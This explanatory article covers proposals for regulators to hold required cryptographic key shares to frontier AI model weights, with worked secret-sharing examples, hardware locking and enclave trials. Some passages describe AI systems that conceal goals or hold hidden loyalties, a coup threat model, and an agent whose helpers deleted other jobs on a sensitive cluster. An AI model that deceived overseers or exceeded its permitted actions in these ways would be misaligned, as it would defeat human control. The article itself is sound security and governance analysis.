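# Government regulators holding key shares to frontier model weights

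## Background: model weights, encryption and the fear of insiders

A government key share is one part of a divided cryptographic key to a frontier AI model, held by a regulator or security agency. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, and a handful of companies build them. If a company divides the key so that it works only with the government's share, the company's leaders cannot decrypt the model alone. Advocates see this as a check on a few executives who may come to control very powerful systems. It would also give government officials some power over those systems, and much of the debate is about how they might use it.

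### Model weights

To train a model, developers start with a large network of arithmetic operations whose numbers are close to random. They give it text to predict or tasks to attempt, and adjust the numbers slightly in whatever direction reduces the error. After a great many adjustments, these numbers, called the model's weights, encode nearly everything the model can do. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described its weights as "multi-terabyte" in its Risk Report of February 2026, so a frontier model fits on a few ordinary hard drives.

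A copy of a model's weights is nearly as useful as the original. Training a frontier model takes a large data centre and scarce specialists, but the finished weights can be copied over a fast connection. Anyone who has them can run as many instances of the model as their hardware allows. They can also train it further at a small fraction of the original cost, for instance to make it less likely to refuse dangerous requests. Because theft leaves the owner's file intact, the owner may not notice it, and nobody can reliably recover a stolen copy. However, the thief doesn't get later versions and still needs many chips to run a frontier model at scale.

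A stolen copy also lacks the safeguards that a company places around its model. Many of these are classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers. Anthropic sells two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, that have identical weights, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) on the security blog ai.rud.is. Fable 5 is on general sale with broader classifiers, while Mythos 5 is open only to invited users because of its hacking ability. Anyone who copied Fable 5's weights would therefore also have Mythos 5.

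### Encryption in storage, in transit and in use

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, itself a long number, can restore it. Encrypting model weights in storage ("at rest") protects them from a thief who steals a disk, and encrypting them in transit protects them from an eavesdropper on the line between two data centres. Neither protects the weights while the model is answering a question, because the processor has to multiply its input by the actual weights. On ordinary hardware, this means the weights are decrypted in memory, where an administrator with deep enough control of the machine can read them. Encryption in storage and in transit therefore offers little protection against the people who run the computers.

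Protecting weights in use requires a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor that can work on decrypted data while hiding it from the machine's operator. The chip encrypts whatever leaves the enclave for ordinary memory, using a key that it never reveals. It can also sign a statement of exactly which software the enclave has loaded, a procedure called attestation. Whoever holds the key to the weights can check that statement and release the key only to an approved program. This protection depends on whether the chip's maker is trustworthy and whether the chip resists tampering, and researchers have extracted secrets from several commercial designs.

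Enclaves for frontier models are still partly at the planning stage. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank what the field most needs. Running weights, code and data inside enclaves ranked fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof hardware module designed specifically for weights ranked eighth.

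A company can also divide the key itself into key shares, each held by a person or body called a keyholder. In a threshold scheme, using the key takes a minimum number of keyholders, such as any three out of five. Another design includes a required share, without which the other shares are useless even when combined. Its holder has a veto, meaning the power to prevent the weights from being decrypted or moved, but not the power to have either done. Control is the power to have the weights decrypted or moved as one chooses, and it takes either enough shares to act or command over the people who hold them.

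### Thieves outside, leaders inside

Who should hold the key shares depends on which threat they are meant to guard against. The more familiar threat is theft by outsiders, above all foreign intelligence services. Anthropic concedes that it cannot reliably stop a state attacker using previously unknown software flaws. In its August document, as reported by ai.rud.is, the company adds that no other frontier developer can either. It expects the problem to grow because its weights run on hardware from more and more providers, with uneven security, and because attackers are improving faster than defences. Theft also becomes more attractive as companies close the legitimate ways of extracting a model's abilities, such as training a rival on its answers.

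This danger is a reason to let very few people near the weights and to involve the state. Gekker and colleagues argue that no single company can handle hostile governments alone, and want the government to share classified intelligence with developers and help vet their staff. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and compared four arrangements for AI. They judged that mandatory standards under a new law, with government inspections and break-in tests, offered the best protection against states but put the heaviest burden on industry. Under such standards, the government would test a company's security without holding a key share required to decrypt the weights.

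The other danger comes from people who already have access. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described it in April 2025 in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. They argue that even dictators need soldiers to follow orders and civil servants to carry out policy, so enough refusals can stop a seizure of power. If AI can do this work instead, a very small group, or one person, could stage a coup even in an established democracy. The paper considers leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials the most likely to try.

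They describe three risk factors. The first is singular loyalty, where an institution replaces its staff with AI systems that obey its leader, which can happen openly. In one of their scenarios, an army under pressure from a foreign rival buys robot soldiers trained to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody decides which takes priority when the two conflict.

Secret loyalties are harder to detect. A chief executive might order the company's AI researchers, by then mostly AI systems, to build a hidden allegiance into the next generation of models. Each generation would pass it to the next, until the armed forces bought systems that had passed every test but would still side with the executive in a crisis. The paper describes company leaders as the most likely source of such loyalties. It cites experiments that had already produced "sleeper agents", models that conceal a goal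 until they have a chance to act on it.

The remaining factor is exclusive access, in which a few executives or officials keep the strongest systems to themselves and use them for weapons design, hacking, persuasion or political strategy. The paper estimates that by 2030 a company could run millions or even billions of copies of an AI system, if AI by then needs no more computation than a human brain. Exclusive access makes the other two factors worse. A chief executive could use superior models to hide a system's loyalties from outside auditors, and a head of state could use them to plan which institutions to automate first.

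All of this is a projection. According to the paper, each factor depends on AI far more capable than the systems of early 2025, and the two kinds of loyalty matter only once armies and governments rely on AI. The first condition looks closer now. In the October 2026 version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic considers it plausible that as soon as early 2027 its systems could automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams in fields that include weapons development and AI itself. A mild form of exclusive access already exists, since companies keep some models in-house. In Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic explained that it routinely trains and tests exploratory models that it does not intend to release. This practice is not sinister, but it lets a company's staff use systems that outsiders cannot.

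Fear of insiders is a reason to divide control of model weights among more people. Forethought recommends security that is "robust against senior executives", shared access to top capabilities for several independent parties, and closer government oversight of AI projects. It also advises governments not to merge AI development into one central project unless other risks make this necessary, because it sees heads of state and generals as potential threats too. A government key share fits the recommendation for security against executives, but it fits the warning about centralisation only if the official who holds it does not simply act for the head of state.

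Protections against the two dangers conflict less when more people hold required key shares than when more people can read the weights. Each additional person who can read the weights is another person a spy could bribe or hack. An additional required keyholder cannot read the weights alone, and a thief who wants to decrypt a stolen file also needs that holder's share. However, a lost or withheld share can stop the company's legitimate work.

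### Who can reach the weights now

Leading companies already have rules to stop any employee from accessing the weights alone. According to its February report, Anthropic requires a second employee to approve each request. The report lists nine further controls, including a cap on outgoing bandwidth that makes moving terabytes of weights out slow and conspicuous. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a comparable account of its practice, partly to meet Californian and European Union requirements. For unreleased weights, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists encryption at rest and in transit, multi-party approval, and detailed logs. It does not list encryption in use, though OpenAI describes the list as incomplete.

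These measures are not designed to stop the people Forethought worries about. Anthropic's current security standard does not cover "sophisticated insiders", defined as insiders who have lasting access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process weights. Until May 2025, the policy expressly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state (Anthropic, 2026).

An approval rule also differs in kind from a divided key. Under an approval rule, software checks that a second person has agreed, but whoever has authority over the software and the staff can change the check or appoint someone more willing to agree. With a properly divided key, the weights stay unreadable until the missing share arrives, even if the chief executive orders otherwise. So it matters who writes the access rules, but little is public about this. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of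 Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed a generic developer from the published frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and other public material. It found access controls described in some detail, but nobody named as responsible for the policy behind them. The companies may well have such a person and not have disclosed it, as the researchers acknowledge.

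The legal language has a similar gap. In the policy framework it offered lawmakers in June, Anthropic (2026) counts the "unauthorized" removal or malicious modification of weights as a critical safety incident. If authorisation comes from a company's leaders, a transfer they order would not obviously qualify.

Anthropic has acknowledged that its own leadership could pose an insider risk. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in February, recommends that once AI can automate research in strategically important fields, developers should be able to show that even insiders with the highest level of access gain no significant help in causing a catastrophe. This would probably require controls or monitoring that apply to everyone "up to and including the company's CEO". The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow it alone.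 Its own plans lean towards monitoring. By January 2027 it aims to have central records of all critical development work and to use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people and models.

Two incidents from the August report show how much the company still had to improve. In one, described by ai.rud.is, an employee whose AI use nobody was logging ran an agent on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent's helpers deleted a large number of other jobs, and the company learned of it only from the deletions. In the other, contractors at outside vendors obtained a credential that let them use Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's strongest models, for about two weeks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* confirms that nobody took any weights. The contractors did not need them, because a person can misuse a running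 model without access to its weights.

No government is publicly known to hold a key share to a frontier model. Under Anthropic's two-person rule, the second approver is an employee. OpenAI gives governments no role in its approvals, though its framework lists American and European agencies as sources of advice on risk and recipients of reports. Anthropic supplies versions of Claude to cleared users on classified American networks, but supplying a model does not mean sharing authority over its weights. Some doubt remains because Anthropic has withheld part of its description of the two-person rule for security reasons.

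Giving a government a required key share would thus be new, because an outsider could then stop a company's leadership by withholding it. The main question about the proposal is whether this would restrain those leaders or eventually shift control of the weights to executive branch officials. The other question is what law a government would need before it could demand a share.

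## How a required key share works

The cryptography behind a required share is decades old and simple enough to work through by hand. A company would encrypt the weights with an ordinary cipher, whose key is perhaps 32 bytes long, and then split only that key into shares.

### Dividing a key

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that any six of them can open but no five can. With padlocks, this takes 462 locks, and each scientist must carry 252 keys. Shamir instead made each share a point on a curve. When two shares are required, the curve is a straight line, and the secret is the height at which it crosses the vertical axis. Each keyholder has a different point elsewhere on the line. Any two keyholders can work out the line and therefore the secret, but one alone can't, because a single point doesn't determine the slope.

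Suppose the secret is 13. The arithmetic is modulo 17, which means that only the remainder after division by 17 counts: 18 becomes 1, and −4 becomes 13. Whoever sets up the scheme picks a slope at random from 0 to 16, say 5, and gets the line

f(x) = 13 + 5x (modulo 17).

The line has the value 18 at x = 1, 23 at x = 2 and 28 at x = 3. Modulo 17, these values become 1, 6 and 11, and each of three keyholders receives one of them as a share, along with its position on the line. The holders of 1 and 6 see that the line rises by 5 per step, so they take one step back from 1 to −4 at x = 0, which is 13 modulo 17. The holders of 6 and 11 find the same slope and take two steps back from 6 to −4. The holders of 1 and 11 see a rise of 10 over two steps, which gives the same slope and the same answer.

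A single share reveals nothing about the secret. The keyholder whose share is 1 knows only that the line passes through that point. The slope would have to be 1 if the secret were 0, 16 if it were 2, and 5 if it were 13. Each of the 17 possible secrets goes with exactly one slope, and every slope was equally likely, so more computing power would not help. This depends on using remainders, because in ordinary arithmetic with positive slopes, someone whose share was 18 would know that the secret was below 18.

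Higher thresholds need curves with more bends. Three points determine a parabola, so a scheme that lets any three of five people recover the secret hides it in a quadratic. *Time to Standardize Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives* (Brandão, Davidson and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. It hides the secret 6 in 6 + 9x + 8x² modulo 11, which gives five friends the shares 1, 1, 6, 5 and 9. Two friends can safely hold the same number because their shares are at different positions on the curve.

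Real schemes use a much larger prime than 17, but as Shamir points out, a share doesn't have to be larger than the secret. A government's share of the key to a multi-terabyte model would fit on a slip of paper.

### Making one share required

In Shamir's basic scheme the shares are interchangeable, so no single holder is needed as long as enough others remain. A required share takes one more step, which Benaloh and Leichter describe as part of a general method in *Generalized Secret Sharing and Monotone Functions* (1990). They split the secret into two random-looking numbers that add up to it, then divide one of them further.

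Suppose the master key to the weights is 4, again modulo 17. The government's part is a random number, say 8. The company's part must then be 13, because 8 + 13 = 21, which is 4 modulo 17. The line above divides 13 into three shares, so the chief executive can take 1, the board 6 and an outside custodian 11. Any two of them can recover 13, but they still learn nothing about the master key. If the government's part were 0, the master key would be 13; if it were 1, 14; and so on through all 17 possibilities. The government cannot work out the master key from its 8 either, even with one of the company's three shares.

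Giving the government extra ordinary shares can also give it a veto, but that veto depends on how many shares exist. Suppose the company issues five shares, gives two to the government and one to each of three other holders, and requires four to use the key. The three other holders can't use it without the government. But if one more share were issued to a fourth company-side holder, those four could. In *Hierarchical Threshold Secret Sharing*, Tassa (2007) gives the example of a bank that wants three employees, at least one of them a manager, to approve a transfer. If managers merely hold more shares than tellers, a large enough group of tellers can always approve a transfer without a manager. Splitting the key by addition avoids this problem because the government's part can't be derived from the company-side shares, however many there are.

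Cryptographers call the full list of groups that can recover a secret its access structure. The only condition on such a list is that adding a member to a sufficient group must leave it sufficient. Benaloh and Leichter show that a scheme exists for any list meeting this condition, although some lists need impractically many shares. The rule "the government and any two of the other three" is easy to implement and needs only one number per holder. Ordinary threshold schemes cannot enforce some other sensible-looking rules. Suppose a company wanted its weights to be decrypted either by the chief executive and the government together or by the board and the custodian together. However the company allotted ordinary shares, the member of each pair with more shares would have at least half the required number. Those two could then decrypt the weights together, although they are not an approved pair.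 Benaloh and Leichter's method avoids this by splitting the key separately for each pair, into two numbers that add up to it.

Under the condition on access structures, a sufficient group stays sufficient when another member joins. A keyholder therefore cannot vote against a decryption and can only withhold its share. A government's refusal would have no effect if someone had secretly copied its share.

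### Two rules for four keyholders

If any three of the four holders in this example can decrypt the weights, the chief executive, the board and the custodian can do so without the government. The government can block them only if one of the three also refuses. If the rule instead requires the government plus any two of the others, those three cannot decrypt the weights without the government, but the government still needs two of them to agree.

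The Banzhaf index, a standard measure of voting power, quantifies this. A member of a group that can act is decisive if the group could not act without that member. A holder's index is its percentage of the decisive positions across all such groups. Under the three-of-four rule, the groups that can act are the four possible trios and the full set. Every member of a trio is decisive, and nobody is decisive in the full set. Each holder therefore has three of the 12 decisive positions, or 25%. Under the government-plus-two rule, the groups that can act are the government with each of the three possible pairs, and the full set. The government is decisive in all four groups and each other holder in two, so the government has four of the ten decisive positions, or 40%, and the others have 20% each.

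A figure of 40% does not separate the government's power to block from its power to act. *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices to Inform the Choice of Voting Rule* (Leech, 2002) argues for two older measures, by the sociologist James Coleman, that do. The power to prevent action is the proportion of sufficient groups in which a holder is decisive. The power to initiate action is the proportion of insufficient groups that would become sufficient if the holder joined. Four holders can form 16 groups, counting the empty one. Under the three-of-four rule, five are sufficient and 11 are not, so the government's power to prevent is 3/5 and its power to initiate is 3/11. Under the government-plus-two rule, the figures are 4/4 and 4/12.

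Making the share required raises the government's power to prevent decryption from 60% to 100%, but raises its power to initiate decryption only from 27% to 33%. The government therefore gains a veto but not control. Leech notes that a member who can block everything is not a dictator, and gives the example of the International Monetary Fund, whose voting system guarantees the United States a veto over certain important decisions.

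All these measures treat every combination of holders as equally likely, as if each holder tossed a coin. Leech defends this as a description of the rights a rule confers rather than a forecast of behaviour. For keyholders, rights and behaviour could differ widely, because a chief executive may dominate the board and a custodian may depend on a government for its licence.

If the government can command the custodian, the two act as one and need only the chief executive or the board to join them. This raises the government's power to initiate from 33% to 60%. If it can command a second holder as well, that power rises to 100%. The government then has control, and the fourth holder's share makes no difference.

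A chief executive who commands the board and the custodian can decrypt the weights under the three-of-four rule but not under the government-plus-two rule. The government has to command two other holders under either rule. Requiring the government's share therefore prevents the company's leaders from decrypting the weights on their own, without changing how hard it is for the government to do so.

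A company could make the government's route harder by requiring more shares from its own side. If the rule required the government's share and all three others, the government would have to command all three other holders. But then every holder has a veto, and one lost share locks everyone out. In 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research ran an online election whose result could be decrypted only by its three trustees together. One trustee lost his key, and the association had to annul the election, according to Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results After Losing Decryption Key* (2025) reports that the association then moved to a two-of-three rule. A government could protect its own share from loss the same way, by dividing it among three vaults so that any two can reconstruct it.

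### Why a backup copy is different

Governments can also hold keys as a backup. The safest way to keep a key secret is to store it in one well-guarded place, but a fire or a death can then destroy it. Shamir observed that keeping copies in several places reduces this risk but creates more opportunities for theft and betrayal. If the government in the example held a copy of the master key, 4, instead of the part 8, it could decrypt any copy of the encrypted weights that it obtained without asking anyone, but it could not stop the company from decrypting them too.

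Suppose the government has such a copy and any two of the other three holders can also decrypt the weights. Of the 16 possible groups, 12 can now decrypt them. The government is decisive in four of those 12, and each other holder is decisive in two.

| Rule | Holder | Banzhaf index | Power to prevent | Power to initiate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any three of four | Each holder | 25% | 60% | 27% |
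| Government plus any two | Government | 40% | 100% | 33% |
| | Each other holder | 20% | 50% | 17% |
| Government has a full copy; otherwise any two of the other three | Government | 40% | 33% | 100% |
| | Each other holder | 20% | 17% | 50% |

The backup copy gives the government control and the required share gives it a veto, yet the Banzhaf figures for the two arrangements are identical. Only Coleman's measures differ, with their values swapped between the two. The phrase "the government holds a key" fits both arrangements, so readers can learn very little from it about what the government can do.

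### Rebuilding the key once, or approving each session

What happens to the key after it is put together matters as much as who can put it together. Shamir imagined a company whose cheque-signing machine accepts magnetic cards from any three executives, builds a temporary copy of the signing key, signs the cheque and destroys the copy. If the machine works as intended, the next cheque again needs three cards. But if somebody reads the key out of the machine's memory, they can sign cheques from then on without any cards. Issuing new shares would not stop them, because Shamir's method for replacing shares leaves the key unchanged.

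Destroying the key is not enough to stop model weights from being used, because decrypted weights work without any key. A signing machine, by contrast, leaves behind only one signed cheque. If the government contributes its share even once on a machine whose memory the company's staff can read, it loses its veto over that model. An unencrypted copy left over from training would have the same effect, even if the government had never contributed its share.

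Threshold decryption guards against theft of the key. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) defines a threshold scheme as one in which several parties jointly carry out a cryptographic operation without ever combining the secret key in one place. Each party computes with its own share of the key and passes on only the result.

The master key from before, 4, can show how this works. Multiplying two powers of the same number adds their exponents. Modulo 103, the powers of 100 repeat every 17 steps, so the exponents behave like the remainders modulo 17 used above. Suppose the encrypted file carries the public number 100, and 100 raised to the master key unlocks it. That is 100⁴, which becomes 81. The government raises 100 to its own part and gets 100⁸, which becomes 72. The company's side gets 100¹³, which becomes 14. Then 72 × 14 = 1,008, which becomes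 81, so the file can be unlocked without anyone assembling the master key. The chief executive and the board can even produce the 14 from their shares, 1 and 6, without assembling the company's part. With numbers this small, anyone could work back from 72 to the government's 8. Real schemes use numbers hundreds of digits long and rely on that calculation being infeasible.

The master key, 4 in this example, never has to exist in one place. In the simple version, one person chooses the key and deals out the shares. If that person works for the company, outsiders can't be sure that no copy remains. Brandão and colleagues describe schemes that create the key already divided. The government would draw its 8 and the company its 13 separately, and the master key would be their sum, which neither has seen. They also describe ways to check contributions. Without such checks, a keyholder who submitted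 9 instead of 8 would change the master key to 5, and the others would see only that decryption had failed.

The theory of threshold decryption is mature, but standards for it are still being developed. In *Threshold Public-Key Encryption* (2025), Brzuska, Klooß and Woo found several definitions of security in use and no dedicated study of how they relate. The NIST call, issued in January 2026, covers threshold versions of both public-key decryption and AES, the cipher most likely to protect a large file. By mid-October, research teams had presented their plans in three rounds of talks, but NIST had not confirmed deadlines for full submissions.

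Threshold decryption protects the key but not what it decrypts. In the example, anyone who sees the 81 can open the file. The keyholders therefore need to send their results to a secure enclave, which the company's staff cannot see inside. Each keyholder would check the enclave's attestation that it had loaded an agreed program, then send its contribution, encrypted so that only that enclave could read it. The enclave would combine the contributions, decrypt the weights internally and run the model. When the session ended, it would erase everything, and the next session would need fresh contributions.

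Under this arrangement the government can refuse repeatedly, provided that the agreed program has no function for writing out the weights and stops on time. The length of a session determines how quickly a refusal takes effect. If sessions last a week, a government that changes its mind on the first day has to wait six more days for the model to stop. A session with no end would be no better than rebuilding the key once.

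It is uncertain how well existing chips could do this. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists enclaves as one way for several parties to share authority over a model, but calls the approach hypothetical and asks for proofs of concept. Nvidia had by then built an enclave into its H100 AI chip, but independent researchers had hardly tested it. Frontier models also need to run across many chips, and most enclave designs could not yet protect a computation spread out in this way.

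Reuel and colleagues also discuss methods that never decrypt the weights. In secure multi-party computation, each party holds a share of every number in the model, and the parties calculate the answer together. In homomorphic encryption, a computer works directly on encrypted numbers, and the parties need their keys only to read the result. Either method would let a government withhold consent for a single answer without anyone having to trust an enclave. But even the best systems they cite ran about 100 times slower than ordinary ones. A company would need roughly 100 times as many chips to offer the same service, so for now a required share for a frontier model depends on enclaves.

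## The proposals, and what each would lock

A required key share can control running the model or moving its weights. Under a run lock, nobody can decrypt and run the model without the share. Under a transfer lock, the company can run the model as it likes on an approved site or set of chips, and needs the share only to move the weights elsewhere. A transfer lock can stop a theft or an unauthorised release, but it doesn't limit what a chief executive does with the model in-house.

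Most of the published proposals come from people working on agreements between states, not on restraining company leaders, and several are only a paragraph or two in a longer work. None fully describes an arrangement in which a regulator holds a required share and the company's side holds the rest, but together they contain most of its parts.

### Locking weights to approved chips

The proposal closest to a regulator's key is model locking. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes it in a "pause button", a set of controls that would let governments halt the largest training runs. The paper takes model locking from *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024). Most of the other controls come from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart,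 2024), a report by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

Companies train frontier models on thousands of chips, and pieces of the weights constantly move between the chips. Under model locking, a secure processor beside each chip controls everything that goes in or out, and encrypts any piece of the weights before it leaves. Other approved chips can decrypt the pieces, so the company's researchers can still train and test the model. To use the model anywhere else, the company needs a decryption key from an oversight body, which would assess the model's risks first. This body could be a national regulator, a treaty organisation or a consortium of safety evaluators. Governments would have to confine large or risky training runs to locked chips and send auditors to check.

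Because the encryption starts during training, no unencrypted copy remains when training ends that someone could use to bypass the lock. A run lock would need the same protection.

On its own, however, model locking is a transfer lock. Al Ramiah and colleagues state that it does not stop the original developer from misusing the model internally, and recommend combining it with limits on training or licences for use. Locking alone would do little to stop the executives Forethought worries about, who could keep the strongest model for themselves without moving it.

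In the simplest version, the oversight body issues whole keys. Like the holder of a backup key, it would have control once it obtained the encrypted weights and suitable chips, even if its legal role was to approve releases. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention a more advanced version in which several parties must jointly authorise a release. That version could use required shares, with the regulator holding one part of the key and the company another.

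No chip on the market does all this. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite Scher and Thiergart's estimate that the mechanism still needs one to five years of research. They rate it as difficult to build because it requires adapting the chip.

The most detailed design for such a chip is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing the AI chip and a "guarantee processor" inside one tamper-proof enclosure. If somebody tried to open it, the device would wipe its secret keys and could also blow microscopic fuses to disable the chip permanently. The processor could encrypt weights so that only certain other flexHEG devices could decrypt them, such as those set up to run the model with its safeguards in place.

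The same hardware could enforce a run lock. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips might require an unexpired licence for some computations, such as those above a certain size. A regulator that issued short-term licences for running a particular model could stop the model by not renewing them. Petrie and colleagues deliberately leave open who would set the rules, which could be anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. The chips might also stop working unless they installed new firmware every few months, and that firmware could change the rules. An update could turn a transfer lock that a company had accepted into a run lock, so the right to write updates matters at least as much as a key share.

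Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of this is feasible, but expect early versions to compromise on security. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider retrofitted devices as well as changes to the chips themselves. Retrofitting would matter a lot to a regulator, because otherwise a company could keep using the chips it already owns.

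A simpler transfer lock needs only chips with secure enclaves and their own private keys. The company encrypts the weights with the public keys of the chips that will run them, so only the private keys stored inside those chips can decrypt them. Scher and Thiergart warn that the lock probably wouldn't withstand physical attacks without substantial hardening, since someone who extracted a chip's private key could decrypt the weights anywhere. A company's own leaders are unusually well placed to mount such an attack because they have the chips.

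Future of Life Institute's *hardware backed compute governance* describes a small demonstration of the same principle, built with the startup Mithril Security. A custodian, representing the model's owner, lends a model to a borrower, who can run it on their own machines but can't read the weights. To constrain a company's leaders this way, a government would have to treat the company as an untrusted borrower of its own model.

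### Two-thirds of nine governments

A plan from January 2026 would give all the shares to governments. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, by the philosopher William MacAskill, proposes that a coalition of democracies build AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. The coalition would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to do the work. "If technically feasible", it would encrypt the weights and distribute parts to the founding governments, and two-thirds of them would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the model. In a footnote, MacAskill suggests Shamir's method, which in practice would mean dividing the decryption key rather than the weights.

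The draft treaty names nine founders. Five are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are important to the supply of chips. Decryption requires two-thirds of the founders, so any six can decrypt the weights and any four can block decryption. The five intelligence partners need one more founder to decrypt. The four chip countries need two more, but can block decryption if they all agree.

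No single country's share is required. Of the 512 possible groups of founders, 130 have at least six members and 382 have fewer. Each founder is decisive in 56 of the 130. On Coleman's measures, each founder's power to prevent decryption is therefore 56/130, or 43%, and its power to initiate decryption is 56/382, or 15%.

MacAskill chose this because the encryption is meant to guard against the United States. Half of the project's computing power would be on American soil, and he worries that the American government might seize full control of the data centres once they had produced AGI. It would have the encrypted weights but would need five other governments' help to decrypt them.

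Under the voting rules, the United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, including when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes as well as two-thirds of the founders, so none could pass without American agreement. This veto over a release would be legal but not cryptographic, since six other founders could decrypt the weights in breach of the treaty. A country that wanted its legal veto to hold in a crisis would presumably also ask for a key share required for decryption.

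The plan can work against a seizure only if it is a run lock that keeps the decrypted weights inside enclaves. The proposal doesn't specify the hardware or how often the founders would have to renew their consent. Frequent renewals would limit what a seizure could achieve, but they would also let any four governments interrupt everyday work that the United States is otherwise entitled to decide on. The contractor that trains the model could also keep an unencrypted copy, unless it did the training on locked chips.

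MacAskill presents the proposal as work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. He has also become more hesitant about an international project since first writing it, partly because he now thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to work out how to make AI do what they intend. He doubts that the United States would accept a companion safeguard that would give the leaders of the other founding countries switches to shut down the data centres. The United States might also resist a rule that let six other governments decrypt the model without its consent.

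### Splitting the model instead of the key

An older proposal, *Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting* (2018) by Martic, Leike and colleagues at DeepMind, would divide the model itself, with each party keeping some of the weights. The model would run only if every party did its part of the calculation, so each party's weights would work somewhat like a required key share. No secure enclave is necessary, because no party's machines ever contain the whole model.

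An incomplete model is far more informative than an incomplete key, which weakens this proposal. Someone who has most of the weights and the training data can train replacements for the rest. Martic and colleagues called this the model completion problem, and measured how much training it took for image classifiers and for agents that play video games. The difficulty depended less on how many weights were missing than on their type and position in the network. They concluded that splitting might be feasible where training is very expensive. Frontier models are very expensive to train, but the companies a government would want to restrain have the data, chips and staff to rebuild a missing part.

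Scher and Thiergart describe a later variant for treaties between states. A monitored data centre would perform a small but crucial part of the computation, such as one of the many layers that process a model's input, and ordinary data centres would do the rest. A regulator that ran the monitored site could stop the model immediately, without waiting for a session to end.

This would slow the model down. Language models write one word fragment at a time, and each fragment would require a round trip to the monitored site. If the round trip took 20 milliseconds, an answer of 1,000 fragments would take 20 seconds longer. The regulator would pay for less computing if it held a smaller part of the model, but a single layer is probably also among the cheaper parts for a frontier company to rebuild. Recent practical trials have used enclaves instead.

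### Trials in which both sides had to approve

Two trials have tested joint approval on real hardware. Both dealt with evaluations in which an outside body wants to test a company's model without revealing its questions, and the company wants to keep its weights secret.

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the first, from 2024. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, ran it with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body now called the AI Security Institute. A researcher wrote the test program using mock versions of the model and the questions. Anthropic and the institute then reviewed and signed the program, which could not run unless both approved. They could also check the enclave's attestation. After both had approved, the real model and questions were encrypted and sent to an enclave on an Nvidia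 H100 chip in Microsoft's cloud. The enclave ran the test, returned the result and shut down.

The computation used stand-ins for the real assets. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, which OpenAI had released publicly in 2019, and the questions were five rows of a biology dataset. The British government could veto the computation, but anyone could have downloaded the model and run it themselves.

The whole procedure took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the data and running the test took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest preparing and approving the program. Trask and colleagues put the slowdown from the enclave itself at under 5%. Half an hour of approval would be trivial for a run lock with weekly sessions, but with hourly sessions it would take up half the regulator's day, unless officials approved a program once and let software renew it.

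OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the 2024 trial missed its central goal because neither side was protecting anything confidential. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced the next trial in August, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. It used a proprietary model, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which is small by frontier standards. AVERI, a research institute that evaluates AI, tested the model on reserved questions that no model had processed before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions. The trial kept the questions hidden from Google and the weights hidden from the evaluators.

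The technical report *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) also addresses a problem that any regulator with a run lock would face. The regulator has to inspect a program to be sure it can't write out the weights, but the program may contain trade secrets. The report proposes letting the company black out parts of its code, and letting the regulator approve the program without reading those parts, if software confirms that they use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

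Google managed this only in part, because its software depended on proprietary functions that would have taken too much engineering to replace. AVERI could not inspect everything but agreed to go ahead. Trask and colleagues also note that Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. An enclave's guarantees hold only if the cloud provider and the chip's maker do not collude, and here the cloud provider also owned the model. AVERI could reasonably accept that risk for a set of test questions, but a government trying to restrain a company's leaders could not let the company verify its own enclave.

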